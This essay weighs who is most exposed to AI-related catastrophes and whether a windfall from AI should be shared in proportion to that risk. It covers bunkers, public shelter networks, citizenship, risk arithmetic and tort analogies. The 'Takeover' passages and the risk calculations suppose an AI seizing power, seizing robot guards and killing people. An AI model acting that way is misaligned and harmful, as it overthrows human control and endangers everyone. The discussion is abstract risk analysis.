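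The best experimental evidence on community-wide masking comes from a randomized trial of weaker equipment, cloth and surgical masks, in about 600 villages in Bangladesh during COVID-19. Promoting the masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13 to 42 percent and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. The effect was modest, but more than half of the people in the villages that received masks still didn't wear them properly. More people would probably wear masks against a deadlier virus, though nobody has measured how many.

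Households can filter their air fairly cheaply. A household fan taped to four or five furnace filters costs around $100, or $25 a person for a family of four, and can clean the air in a bedroom many times an hour. This helps when one person in the home is already ill. A fan that blows filtered air into a taped-up room might cost a few hundred dollars. Like the Swiss overpressure system, it raises the air pressure inside to keep unfiltered air from leaking in, which would help mainly against germs that survive outdoors. Both devices need electricity, and nobody knows how well families could keep the second one running for months.

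At $30 each, respirators for everyone in the United States would cost about $10 billion. One $3 million apartment in the Survival Condo costs as much as 100,000 respirators. But $30 is close to what health systems in many low-income countries spend per person each year, so even this cheap protection would probably go first to people in rich countries unless someone else paid.

### Famine and blackouts

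Surviving a nuclear winter takes years of food, which is cheap for people with savings. A person who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day needs about 230 kilograms of dry grain and beans a year, or about 1,150 kilograms for five years. At $1 a kilogram, the five-year supply costs about $1,150, roughly a year's income for someone living on $3 a day.

Stockpiling food privately works only for people who buy early, and only if few others do, because the world doesn't store enough food for everyone to buy five years' worth. Other people would also be more tempted to take a private stockpile as they got hungrier. We can only guess whether its owners could keep it, though the amount of food they would need is easy to calculate.

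To get through a power failure lasting weeks or months, people mainly need stored water, food, medicine and a way to keep warm, not a bunker. Governments have begun to encourage this. Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026) reports that Britain is preparing a campaign to get households to store canned food, and that Sweden is building national reserves of food, fuel and power.

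Retreats that promise to run indefinitely are less convincing. The developer of the Survival Condo told Osnos that its residents could live on farmed fish and vegetables grown indoors, with power from wind and geothermal energy. Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, calls such closed systems brittle because a sealed farm, unlike an ordinary one, can't replace a contaminated bed of soil. He adds that private islands depend on deliveries of basic goods and on people to service their solar panels and water filters. Rushkoff, a media theorist, concludes that bunkers have very little chance of protecting anyone. That conclusion is reasonable for a collapse lasting ten years but too strong for a two-month blackout, which stored food would cover.

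### Takeover

Altman's 2023 remark is probably right about a takeover that has already succeeded, because a bunker, like a remote island, only helps people wait for a danger to pass. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that bunker occupants depend on spare parts and outside workers, which could disappear with the human economy.

Greenblatt and others dispute A. Nobody's assumption that the AI would want every human dead. But even if they are right, a shelter would make little difference. If the AI spared humans, most people outside the shelter would survive too. A shelter would save its owner only if the AI killed people on the surface and either overlooked those below or didn't bother with them. A bunker that appears in building permits, suppliers' invoices and satellite pictures would be hard to overlook.

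During the struggle beforehand, a shelter could protect people from bombs and germs, as in any other war. *AI #117*, an edition of a newsletter on AI, likewise predicts that a bunker would be useless "against the AGI itself" but might help briefly against other threats early on. The table gives rough estimates of how much a good shelter could lower the risk of dying for someone who reaches it in time.

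| Hazard | Time inside | How far it could lower the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blast | Hours | A lot at the edge of the damage, very little at the center | Weapons tests and wartime bombing |
| Fallout | Two days to two weeks | By nine tenths or more | Measured for radiation, guessed for deaths |
| Epidemic | Months to more than a year | By most of it, if nobody brings the virus in | Measured for islands, guessed for households |
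| Famine | Years | Almost entirely, while the food lasts and nobody takes it | Arithmetic for food, guessed for security |
| Grid failure | Weeks to months | By perhaps half or more | Guessed |
| Takeover | Unknown | Somewhat during the fighting, hardly at all afterwards | Guessed |

### Getting in and keeping control

Osnos found that wealthy survivalists generally expected society to break down gradually, leaving them time to travel to their shelters. That is plausible for an epidemic or growing unrest, but not for a surprise attack. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, while a flight from San Francisco to New Zealand takes around 13 hours, and even the Kansas silo is several hours away. One head of an investment firm told Osnos that he kept a helicopter fueled at all times, but he would still need a pilot who was nearby and willing to leave his own family.

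Swiss residents have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Owners use their shelters as wine cellars and storerooms, and legally have five days to empty them and set up the bunks. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Stratégie globale concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025) calculates that 29 percent of residents commute to jobs outside their home municipality during a working week, so an attack with little warning could catch them far from the shelters near their homes. The office plans simpler refuges for these commuters, without filters against radioactive dust, germs or gas.

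Guards are a problem only for private shelters. Rushkoff describes a meeting with five very rich men, at least two of them billionaires, who wanted his advice on surviving a collapse. One had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he gave the signal. Another asked how to keep authority over his guards once money was worthless. The men considered secret locks on the food, disciplinary collars and robot guards. The BBC's reporter met a billionaire's former bodyguard who said the security team would kill their boss and take the bunker.

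These stories come from unnamed people, and the bodyguard may have been showing off. But the difficulty is real, because an employer's power over armed guards depends on banks and courts that would no longer exist. Rushkoff advised the men to treat their guards as friends now, and they rolled their eyes. Robot guards might solve the problem in a famine or a blackout, but in an AI takeover, the AI would take control of them before any human guards.

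A public shelter has places for the neighbors too, so fewer people have a reason to break in. JC Cole, who is building farms near New York where investors could take refuge, came to a similar conclusion about food. He told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby asking for something to eat. He therefore wants to help the surrounding region feed itself, but nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about him.

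### Countries that shelter everyone

VOA's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* reports that a 1963 law guarantees each of Switzerland's 9 million residents a place in a shelter. But some city centers and outlying areas have too few places, while some tourist resorts have more places than residents. Finland's government counts about 50,500 shelters. It requires owners of large buildings to include them, so people in detached rural houses often have none.

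| Country | Shelter places | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 9 million | About 100% |
| Finland | About 4.8 million | About 85% |
| Germany | About 480,000, many needing repair | Less than 1% |
| United Kingdom | No public network | Close to 0% |

Euromaidan Press' *12 emergency zones, bunkers, and blackout plans* (2025) reports that Britain has classified plans to divide the country into 12 emergency zones and, in the worst cases, would move the government into underground bunkers. Access to a British shelter therefore depends more on high office than on wealth.

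Public shelters are cheap for the protection they provide. A Swiss homebuilder who doesn't include a shelter generally pays 1,400 francs for each missing place. The developer of the Survival Condo spent about $20 million on room for 75 people, or $267,000 each, although his residents get more food and comfort. Newser's *Switzerland Decides It's Time to Upgrade Civilian Bunkers* puts the cost of modernizing the Swiss network at about $1.2 billion over 15 years, or roughly $9 per resident per year. The network took decades to build, though, so a country that starts during a crisis can't buy the same protection at that price.

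Swiss planners decided against giving everyone gas masks because the shelters made them unnecessary and masks would have been much more expensive to supply and teach people to use. That makes sense for a country that already has the shelters and mostly fears bombs, but the reasoning doesn't apply to an epidemic, when people have to keep working and can't spend a year in a basement.

The Swiss network also offers little protection against hunger. People can stay in the shelters for weeks, but the authorities plan for stays of a few hours or days and tell residents to bring their own food. Switzerland grows only about half of its food. Its residents could survive the fallout from a large war and then starve, as could people in Germany.

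### Residence and citizenship

A cleaner who rents a single room in Zurich has a better chance of reaching a fallout shelter than many millionaires in London. Swiss planners count everyone who has lived in the country for more than a year, including refugees, so she doesn't need to be a citizen. But citizenship decides where most people are allowed to live, and someone from a poor country usually can't move to Zurich for its shelters.

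Public programs also protect far more people than private ones could. The world has about 3,000 billionaires. If half of them each owned a refuge for 50 people, those refuges would hold 75,000 people. Switzerland and Finland together have shelter places for nearly 14 million.

Citizenship matters even more when borders close. In March 2020 New Zealand barred almost everyone except its citizens and permanent residents. Peter Thiel, a citizen since 2011, could still have entered, but Sam Altman, an American, would probably have needed an exemption unless he had flown there earlier. Even New Zealanders with no savings had a right to enter that Altman lacked, although many citizens later waited months for a place in a quarantine hotel.

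Thiel's case also shows that wealth can help a person get citizenship. RTÉ reports that he had spent only 12 days in New Zealand when it made him a citizen, although applicants normally have to live there for most of five years. Wealthy people can sometimes buy citizenship as well as a bunker, but they have to act before the crisis starts and choose a country that will still let people in.

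## Adding up the risks for different people

A billionaire with a New Zealand passport and a large store of food has bought protection against several hazards at once. But most people are safer from some hazards and more exposed to others, so to find out who is most exposed overall, we have to compare the hazards.

### Four people

The table compares four imaginary people: a 10-year-old girl in a village in Azerbaijan, a 35-year-old nurse in a large Indian city, a 40-year-old engineer who lives beside a data center in northern Virginia, and a 60-year-old billionaire who has a well-stocked retreat in New Zealand and reaches it in time. The entries are judgments rather than measurements, and "higher" and "lower" mean relative to the average person's risk worldwide.

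| Hazard | Girl | Nurse | Engineer | Billionaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | Unclear | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Nuclear explosions | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Famine after a nuclear war | Higher | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |
| Long blackout | Lower | Higher | Unclear | Lower |
| Strike on a data center | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
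| Fighting during an AI takeover | Unclear | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Extinction-level outcome | Same | Same | Same | Same |

A virus might reach the girl's village late, but she would get poor care if she caught it. Her village is unlikely to be a missile target, but Azerbaijan buys much of its wheat from Russia and Kazakhstan, which would have little to sell during a nuclear winter.

The nurse is the most exposed, because she lives in a crowded city in a country with nuclear weapons and her job brings her into contact with infected people. WHO's *Health and Care Worker Deaths during COVID-19* (2021) estimates that 80,000 to 180,000 health and care workers died of the disease between January 2020 and May 2021. The middle estimate of 115,500 is about one death for every 1,200 such workers worldwide, though it doesn't show how many of them caught the virus at work.

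The engineer can work from home during an epidemic, but he lives within an hour's drive of the Pentagon. Living that close to it probably adds much more to his risk than the data center next door does, so counting the entries in each column would be misleading.

For the girl, the nurse and the engineer, the advantages and disadvantages partly cancel. Only the billionaire might have the lowest risk on every row, and he would have to get to New Zealand. If he is in his San Francisco office when a war starts, he is in about as much danger as the engineer. He might also do badly in a coup, because he has the most property to confiscate.

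### Two halves of humanity

To see how much such differences could matter, suppose humanity is divided into two equal groups, and people in one group are three times as likely to die in a partial catastrophe as people in the other.

The ratio of three is an assumption, and nobody knows what the ratio would be in an AI catastrophe. Cristina and colleagues cite a roughly 40-fold difference between countries in deaths from the 1918 influenza, but that compares the extremes, and the gap between two halves of the world would be much smaller.

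In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that a takeover has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, and that in the other 75 percent of cases about 35 percent of people die. For the two groups to average 35 percent with a ratio of three, 52.5 percent of the more exposed group and 17.5 percent of the safer group must die. The total risks are then:

More exposed group: 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.525) = 64.4 percent

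Safer group: 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.175) = 38.1 percent

The more exposed group's total risk is 1.69 times the safer group's.

Levin gave a 29 percent chance of extinction or something close to it, and an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people. If those intermediate outcomes kill half of humanity on average, they kill 75 percent of the more exposed group and 25 percent of the safer one:

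More exposed group: 0.29 + (0.08 × 0.75) = 35 percent

Safer group: 0.29 + (0.08 × 0.25) = 31 percent

The ratio is only 1.13. This ignores Levin's remaining 63 percent, in which fewer than 1 percent of people die. If half a percent died on average in those cases, including them would raise the ratio to 1.14.

Now suppose the more exposed group is ten times as likely to die in a partial catastrophe. On Greenblatt's figures, 63.6 percent of the more exposed group and 6.4 percent of the safer group die when humanity survives. On Levin's, 90.9 and 9.1 percent die, respectively, in the intermediate outcomes. Adding the risks as before gives the totals below.

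| Estimate | Ratio in partial catastrophes | More exposed group's total risk | Safer group's total risk | Ratio of total risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, if a takeover happens | 3 | 64.4% | 38.1% | 1.69 |
| Greenblatt, if a takeover happens | 10 | 72.7% | 29.8% | 2.44 |
| Levin, overall | 3 | 35.0% | 31.0% | 1.13 |
| Levin, overall | 10 | 36.3% | 29.7% | 1.22 |

Only Greenblatt's percentages are conditional on a takeover, so the table doesn't show that he is more pessimistic. If the chance of a takeover were 20 percent, his 64.4 and 38.1 percent would become 12.9 and 7.6 percent. Their ratio would still be 1.69, but the difference would shrink from 26 percentage points to 5.

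The ratio depends heavily on how likely extinction is after a takeover. In Greenblatt's later, gloomier figures, that chance is about a third, and a threefold gap in partial catastrophes then gives a total ratio of about 1.5. A reader who commented on his notes gave at most a 15 percent chance that AIs would care about people even a little. If that chance were 15 percent and caring saved people four times out of five, about 88 percent of takeovers would end in extinction, and the ratio would be 1.05.

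A threefold gap may also be too large for deaths from industrial expansion, since the AIs would decide whom to spare. If the gap applies only to deaths in the fighting, and industrial expansion kills the same share of both groups, the ratio based on his original figures falls from 1.69 to about 1.35.

### Why the total is more equal than its parts

These results all follow from one formula:

ratio of total risks = 1 + (k − 1) × s

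Here k is the ratio between two people's risks of dying in partial catastrophes, and s is the share of the safer person's total risk that comes from partial catastrophes. On Greenblatt's figures, partial catastrophes account for 13.1 of the safer group's 38.1 percentage points of risk. That makes s 0.344, and 1 + (2 × 0.344) is 1.69. On Levin's figures, they account for only 2 of 31 points.

As long as extinction is possible, s is less than 1, so the ratio of total risks is smaller than the ratio within partial catastrophes. As extinction makes up more of the total risk, s approaches zero and the ratio of total risks approaches 1.

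This limits how much the billionaire's retreat can reduce his risk. Even if it protected him completely from every partial catastrophe, his risk after a takeover would still be 25 percent on Greenblatt's figures, compared with 51 percent for the average person. On Levin's figures, his overall risk would fall only from 33 percent to 29 percent, or by about an eighth.

The formula uses people's combined risk from all partial catastrophes, which is usually more equal than their risk from any one of them. Suppose epidemics cause two thirds of the deaths in partial catastrophes and blackouts cause the rest. If one group is three times as likely as another to die from epidemics, but a third as likely to die from blackouts, its combined risk is only 1.4 times the other group's. On Greenblatt's figures, the ratio of total risks falls to 1.19.

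With 4 billion people in each group, the 26-point difference in Greenblatt's figures means about a billion more expected deaths in the more exposed half of humanity. Even Levin's 4-point difference would mean 160 million more.

### Many smaller disasters

Total exposure could be very unequal if AI caused many disasters and extinction were unlikely. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 18 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That adds up to at least 1.8 expected catastrophes in five years, or at least 27 in the 75 years to 2100 if the rate stayed the same. This total probably counts some events twice, since an AI-assisted bioweapon could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Some of the catastrophes might also be purely financial.

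But suppose there were 27 and each killed a million people. The average person would have a 0.34 percent chance of dying in one of them. The inequality in people's total risk would depend on the chance of extinction by 2100, which the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.38 percent. If one half of humanity were three times as likely as the other to die in the 27 disasters, its total risk would be 1.11 times the other half's with the experts' figure and 1.62 times with the superforecasters'.

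The disasters would therefore have to be very large or very frequent to outweigh even a small chance of extinction. A 3 percent chance of extinction is as dangerous to the average person as 240 disasters that each kill a million people, or about five that each kill 50 million. An event that kills 50 people, LEAP's lower threshold, adds about one in 160 million to the average person's risk of dying.

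LEAP's forecasters most often expected such smaller events to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If they are right, these events would endanger people in war zones and in cities that rely on computer networks more than the girl in her village.

Exposure is also likely to be more unequal over the next few years than over the century, because the tournament's experts thought extinction accounted for less of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 (6 percent) than by 2100 (25 percent). If partial catastrophes killed 30 percent of people on average, and more exposed people were three times as likely to die in them as less exposed people, their total risk would be about 2.4 times as high by 2030 and 1.6 times as high by 2100.

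### Counting lost power

Greenblatt's figures leave out what the survivors of a takeover lose by living without power. If such a life is a fifth as bad as dying, the more exposed group's expected loss after a takeover would rise from 64.4 to 71.5 percent of a death, and the safer group's from 38.1 to 50.5 percent. The ratio between them would fall from 1.69 to 1.42, because a larger share of the safer group survives to suffer this loss.

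Losing power to other people could have the opposite effect, because some people would gain. Suppose that, on top of the risks in Levin's totals of 35 and 31 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that a small group seizes power without killing anyone. If being persecuted by the new rulers is as bad as death, this adds 20 points to the total for someone they would persecute. If one of the rulers' friends would gain half as much as the persecuted person would lose, it subtracts 10 points from the friend's total. If the persecuted person belongs to the more exposed group and the friend to the safer one, their totals are 55 and 21 percent, and the ratio rises from 1.13 to 2.6.

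These weights are invented. If the gains were larger, the friend's total could fall to zero or below. He would then expect to break even or benefit from the danger, and a ratio would no longer mean anything. The rule that total risks are more equal than the risks in partial catastrophes holds only if nobody gains.

Some countries also have more freedom to lose than others. LEAP's median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The eight include India and the United States, so the nurse and the engineer could both lose rights they now have. The girl has fewer rights to lose because one family has ruled Azerbaijan since 1993.

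### Years of life at stake

Everyone would have the same chance of dying in an extinction, but younger people would generally lose more years of life. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* lists a remaining life expectancy of 70.7 years for a 10-year-old girl and 21.1 years for a 60-year-old man, based on 2022 death rates. She would therefore lose more than three times as many years as he would.

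If a takeover happened, each of the four people could expect to lose a number of years equal to their years left multiplied by their total risk from Greenblatt's figures. The table uses the threefold gap and assumes that those who die do so soon after the takeover and that age doesn't affect the chance of surviving.

| Person | Years left | Expected loss in the safer group | Expected loss in the more exposed group |
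|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 10 | 70.7 | 27 years | 46 years |
| Nurse, 35 | 46.5 | 18 years | 30 years |
| Engineer, 40 | 37.7 | 14 years | 24 years |
| Billionaire, 60 | 21.1 | 8 years | 14 years |

Even if the girl were in the safer group and the billionaire in the more exposed one, she would lose about twice as many years as he would. Age therefore matters more in this calculation than a threefold difference in the risk of dying in a partial catastrophe.

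A slow extinction would widen the gap between young and old. If everyone died 20 years after the takeover, the girl would still lose about 51 years in expectation. The billionaire would lose fewer than five, because he would have a 43 percent chance of dying before then anyway and few years left if he didn't.

An epidemic can be worse for the old or for the young. At the fatality rates in New York in the spring of 2020, an infected woman of 30 lost about 11 days of expected life and a woman of 80 lost about 163, because the older woman was much more likely to die, even though she had far fewer years left. In the 1918 influenza, by contrast, death rates were high among children under 5, adults from 20 to 40, and people of 65 and older, according to US government findings cited in *Covid-19*, a paper on insuring pandemic risk. In such an epidemic, the girl and the billionaire would both be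 at lower risk than the nurse.

All four people's years come from an American life table, although people in many countries die younger than Americans. Life expectancy at birth is 86.7 years in Monaco and 55 in Nigeria, according to Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. A common table seems fairer because using each country's own would make a poor child's death count for less on the grounds that she was already likely to die young.

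The choice of life table affects how poor countries compare with rich ones. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left because they die earlier. If the same life table were used for every country, people in poor countries would have more years at stake on average because they are younger.

Bostrom also considers what people could gain from superintelligence. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Compared with that future, the girl and the billionaire would lose the same amount by dying now, whatever their ages. But nobody would have those 1,400 years without superintelligence, so the harm it does is better measured against the lives people would otherwise have had.

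Smaller gains would put the young and the old in conflict. By Bostrom's reasoning, launching superintelligence raises a person's life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below:

1 − (years left without it ÷ years left if it goes well)

If success added 20 years to every life, the limit would be 22 percent for the girl and 49 percent for the billionaire. At a risk of 35 percent, a launch would lengthen his expected life and shorten hers. Bostrom therefore thinks that old people should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. He says the same of poor people, whose lives could improve more. Because the girl is both young and poor, she has reasons to want to wait and reasons to want an earlier launch.

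Some people would object to counting every year equally. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better. The girl would then have 60 years at stake and the billionaire 10, so the gap would grow from about threefold to sixfold. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because old people are often ill or lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

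## What follows for shares proportional to exposure

Exposure-proportional shares divide the windfall in proportion to each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, so someone with twice the risk gets twice the money. Suppose the windfall comes to $10,000 per person on average, and half of humanity is three times as likely as the other half to die in a partial catastrophe.

Greenblatt's figures, published with Redwood Research, put the total risk after a takeover at 64.4 percent for the more exposed half and 38.1 percent for the safer half, an average of about 51. The more exposed half would get about $12,600 each (64.4 ÷ 51.25 × $10,000) and the safer half about $7,400. Levin's estimates in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* put the totals at 35 and 31 percent, so the payments would be about $10,600 and $9,400. If the gap in partial catastrophes were tenfold, the payments would be $14,200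 and $5,800 on Greenblatt's figures, and $11,000 and $9,000 on Levin's.

### The case for proportional shares

If the money is compensation for risk, a flat payment treats people at higher risk worse than everyone else. On Greenblatt's figures, $10,000 per person works out to $155 per percentage point of risk for the more exposed half and $262 for the safer half. An employer would make a similar mistake by giving office clerks and bomb-disposal crews the same danger money.

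Uncertainty about the risks doesn't automatically favor equal shares, because they also rest on an estimate that everyone's exposure is the same. The evidence from epidemics and famines makes that hard to believe. Suppose officials sort people into the two halves and get one person in five wrong. On Greenblatt's figures, a fifth of people would get about $5,100 too much or too little and everyone else would get the right amount, for an average error of about $1,000. Equal shares would give everyone about $2,600 too much or too little. Sorting therefore has the smaller average error as long as officials are right more than half the time. If we think one large error is worse than several small ones and square the errors before averaging them, officials have to be right more than three times out of four.

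Proportional payments could also make AI safer for the people most at risk. If developers owed more for each person they put in greater danger, they could save money by paying for vaccine factories or food reserves in badly prepared countries. But this works only if the total bill rises with the risk. Developers who owe a fixed percentage of their profits would save nothing by reducing the risk, because that would change only how the recipients divide the money.

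### The case for equal shares

The sorting calculation assumed that officials knew the size of the gap between the two halves, but they don't. If they used Greenblatt's figures and Levin's were right, each person in the safer half would get $7,400 instead of $9,400. That $2,000 error is larger than the $600 error that equal shares would produce. A proportional scheme can therefore be less fair than an equal one by its own standard. Which figures are right depends largely on whether an AI that had taken over would spare people, which no fund administrator can find out.

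It is also unclear who belongs in which half. If nuclear war is the main danger short of extinction, the engineer in northern Virginia belongs in the more exposed half and would get $12,600, while the girl in Azerbaijan probably belongs in the safer half and would get $7,400. People who favor proportional shares often expect them to help the poor instead. They could exclude people who chose the risk, such as programmers at AI companies, who also get salaries for their work, but this wouldn't exclude the engineer if all he did was buy a house near the Pentagon.

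Governments would first have to agree on what to measure. Shares based on the years of life at stake instead of the chance of death would favor the young, and shares that also counted lost freedom would favor people in democracies. Each choice would move trillions of dollars between large groups, and every group would have an incentive to argue for the measure that favored it.

The direct cost of measurement is a weaker objection. Assessing 8 billion people at $50 each would cost $400 billion, which is only half of 1 percent of an $80 trillion windfall. Appeals and delays would probably do more damage, since some people would die while waiting. Officials would also need to know where everyone lives and works, how healthy they are, and perhaps what emergency supplies they keep at home. To pay equal shares, officials need to know only that a person exists and hasn't already collected.

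Equal payments already do more for poor people, too. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $10,000 is about nine years' income, while an American who earns $60,000 a year makes that much in two months. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a state is extremely rich, it may hardly matter whether it gives away 0.1 percent of its output or 10 percent, as long as it gives something. If shares were proportional to exposure and averaged $40,000 a year, even the safer half would get about $30,000 on Greenblatt's figures. This is a good argument if the purpose of sharing is to make people's lives better, but it is weaker if the windfall settles a debt, because a debtor owes the same amount even when the creditor is already comfortable.

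### Poverty that AI did not cause

Some people are more exposed because they are poor, and AI developers didn't make them poor. A developer might say it owes the girl for the virus but not for the missing clinic.

English courts have dealt with a much smaller version of this problem. In 1999 a negligent driver damaged the car of a Mr. Lagden, who was unemployed and couldn't afford to rent a replacement. He got one on credit from a company that pursued the other driver's insurer for the money. The company charged £659.76, well above the ordinary rental price, and the insurer refused to pay the extra. The House of Lords ruled in *Lagden v. O'Connor* (2003) that the insurer had to pay all of it because Mr. Lagden had no cheaper way to get a car, although a driver who could afford to rent one could have claimed only the ordinary rate.

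The judges relied on an old rule that a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him. If a small blow kills a man with an unusually thin skull, the attacker is still liable for the death. In 1933 the same court had declined to extend this rule to poverty. A ship had sunk a dredger whose owners couldn't afford to buy another, and the court wouldn't make the shipowners pay the extra cost of renting one. In 2003 the House of Lords abandoned that position and held that the rule covers "the economic state of the victim" as well as physical weakness, provided the loss was foreseeable.

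By this reasoning, the developer owes for the girl's whole risk, including the part that comes from the missing clinic. The loss is foreseeable, since researchers have published estimates for at least 20 years of how many more people would die in poor countries during a pandemic. The analogy isn't perfect, because the driver was negligent while a developer may have broken no law. But the Risk Compensation Principle doesn't require fault, only that one party's activity puts others at risk.

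The rule has a limit that would hurt the poor. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* (2024), a guide to Canadian law, explains that a defendant need not pay for harm that an unstable condition would have caused anyway. Someone who injures a man with a failing back owes him for the extra damage but not for the decline already under way. Applied strictly to AI, this limit would reduce the claim of a child in a country where people die young, because she had fewer expected years to lose. A scheme could avoid this by using one life table for everyone, but it would then award her more than a court might.

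Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, defined being poor as being unable to pay without sacrifices that nobody could reasonably expect of the person, and he admitted that this was open-ended. Lord Hope suggested that in practice the line would fall between people who had a credit or debit card and people who didn't, which is a crude test but one that a judge can check quickly.

### People who bought protection

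Suppose a woman buys a five-year supply of grain and beans for $1,150, and it lowers her total risk by five percentage points. On Greenblatt's figures, a proportional scheme with an average share of $10,000 pays about $195 for each point of risk, so her share would fall by about $980. The food would then cost her about $2,130 in total, almost twice its price. If many people noticed this, fewer would prepare, and more would die in a famine.

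The same thing could happen to governments. A country that spent decades building shelters would lower its residents' shares, while a country that did nothing would collect the full amount.

The best reply is to count the cost of protection as part of the loss. The woman wouldn't have spent $1,150 without the danger, so she has lost that money to AI, just as her neighbor has lost some safety. Courts already reason this way. The House of Lords held that a wrongdoer has to bear the foreseeable costs a victim runs up trying to limit the damage, such as the cost of Mr. Lagden's rented car.

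The law covers only reasonable costs and makes deductions for extra benefits, so the billionaire could not claim the full cost of his retreat in New Zealand, even though this principle, taken literally, would let him. In an earlier case, a Mrs. Dimond had used the same kind of credit service as Mr. Lagden, though she could have afforded an ordinary rental. Most of the judges thought that she could not recover the part of the fee that paid for additional services. The retreat doubles as a holiday home, so the same reasoning would deduct the part of its cost that pays for that use.

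It would be simpler to ignore what people buy and set shares by where they live and what work they do. The woman would keep her $980, which covers most of the food, and nobody would have to inspect her pantry or check her receipts. The scheme would need a cutoff date so that people couldn't move into a dangerous area to collect.

### The price of a life

Economists often put a price on risk by asking what people will pay to avoid it. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman used $9.6 million for the United States in a 2017 paper and adjusted it for income in other countries, which gave about $275,000 for India.

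Suppose AI adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death for the engineer in Virginia and three times that for the nurse in India. At these prices he would be due $960 and she about $83, so he would get almost 12 times as much money for a third of the risk.

Using lower values of life in poor countries is reasonable when people pay for their own safety. If India's government valued each life at $9.6 million, it might spend so much on crash barriers that it had little left for schools, and most Indians might not want that. This reasoning doesn't apply when somebody else is paying. The nurse gives up nothing to receive a larger share of the windfall, and her willingness to accept $83 mostly shows that she needs the money. Governments already use a single value within their own borders. American regulators don't value a death in Mississippi below one in Connecticut, although people in Connecticut earn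 more.

If every life is given the same value, each person's share depends only on their risk, and the value affects only the total. Levin's figures imply an average risk of 33 percent, which at $9.6 million a life comes to about $3.2 million per person, or $25 quadrillion for the whole world. Even the much larger economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, which produces $6 quadrillion a year, would need about four years to produce that much. This total is too low, because it relies on prices for tiny risks, and people would demand far more per percentage point of risk to accept a one-in-three chance of death.

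A share of $10,000 for a 33 percent risk is about $30,000 per expected death, roughly a ninth of the value for India. Such payments could therefore be at most a fair division of an inadequate sum, not full compensation.

### Paying people who were not harmed

A windfall exists only if AI goes well enough for someone to make a fortune and for others to be alive to share it. Unlike ordinary insurance, which pays after a loss, a share of the windfall pays when the disaster hasn't happened. A critic could therefore say that the girl's check doesn't compensate her for any loss.

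If a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger on an empty one, most people would say he has wronged her, even though she is unhurt. Legal philosophers disagree about whether she has also suffered a harm that calls for compensation. Danger money is a more useful comparison. A diver on an oil rig gets extra pay for every dangerous shift, and he keeps it even when nothing happens. Unlike the diver, the stranger never agreed to the risk or to a rate of pay for it. That makes it harder to say how much she should get, but it hardly weakens her claim to something.

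Compensation for actual harm should still come before compensation for risk. If AI helped someone start an epidemic that killed 50 million people, and ten years later brought the AI's owners an $80 trillion windfall, the families of the dead would have a stronger claim to the money than people who were only in danger. Paying them $100,000 for each death would cost $5 trillion, about 6 percent of the windfall, and the rest could still go to everyone else.

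Developers could also pay while the danger lasts instead of waiting for the windfall. This would reach people who later died, but there is much less money to share now. A levy that raised $100 billion a year would give each person $12.50 annually. The money would probably do more good if governments spent it on respirators and food reserves, which would help in the disasters that would prevent a windfall.

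### When equal risk means larger disasters

A government that prefers equal risk because it seems fairer may have to accept a higher chance that several people die together, as Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose officials must choose between two policies. Under the first, Ann will certainly die and Bob will certainly live. Under the second, each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies, and the second seems fairer, but it carries a 25 percent chance that both die and a 25 percent chance that neither does.

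If Ann's chance of dying is *p*, Bob's is *q*, and the two risks are independent, both die with probability *pq*. When *p* + *q* stays the same, *pq* is largest when the two chances are equal, so spreading a fixed amount of risk more evenly always raises the chance that both die. Someone who judges policies by the number of deaths and always prefers the more equal risk must therefore accept a higher chance of two deaths in return for a higher chance of none. Someone who is especially anxious to avoid large disasters must prefer the less equal risk.

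*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports that most of the people given choices of this kind cared more about avoiding large disasters than about spreading risk equally.

*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the risks people face beforehand from fairness in who eventually dies. Extinction, an extreme case, would be perfectly equal on both counts. A 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die gives each person a 10 percent risk of death, and so does a disaster that is certain to kill 800 million people chosen at random. Almost everyone would consider the possible extinction worse, although it treats people more equally once the outcome is known. A government could also equalize exposure by tearing down its shelters, so equal exposure is a poor goal in itself.

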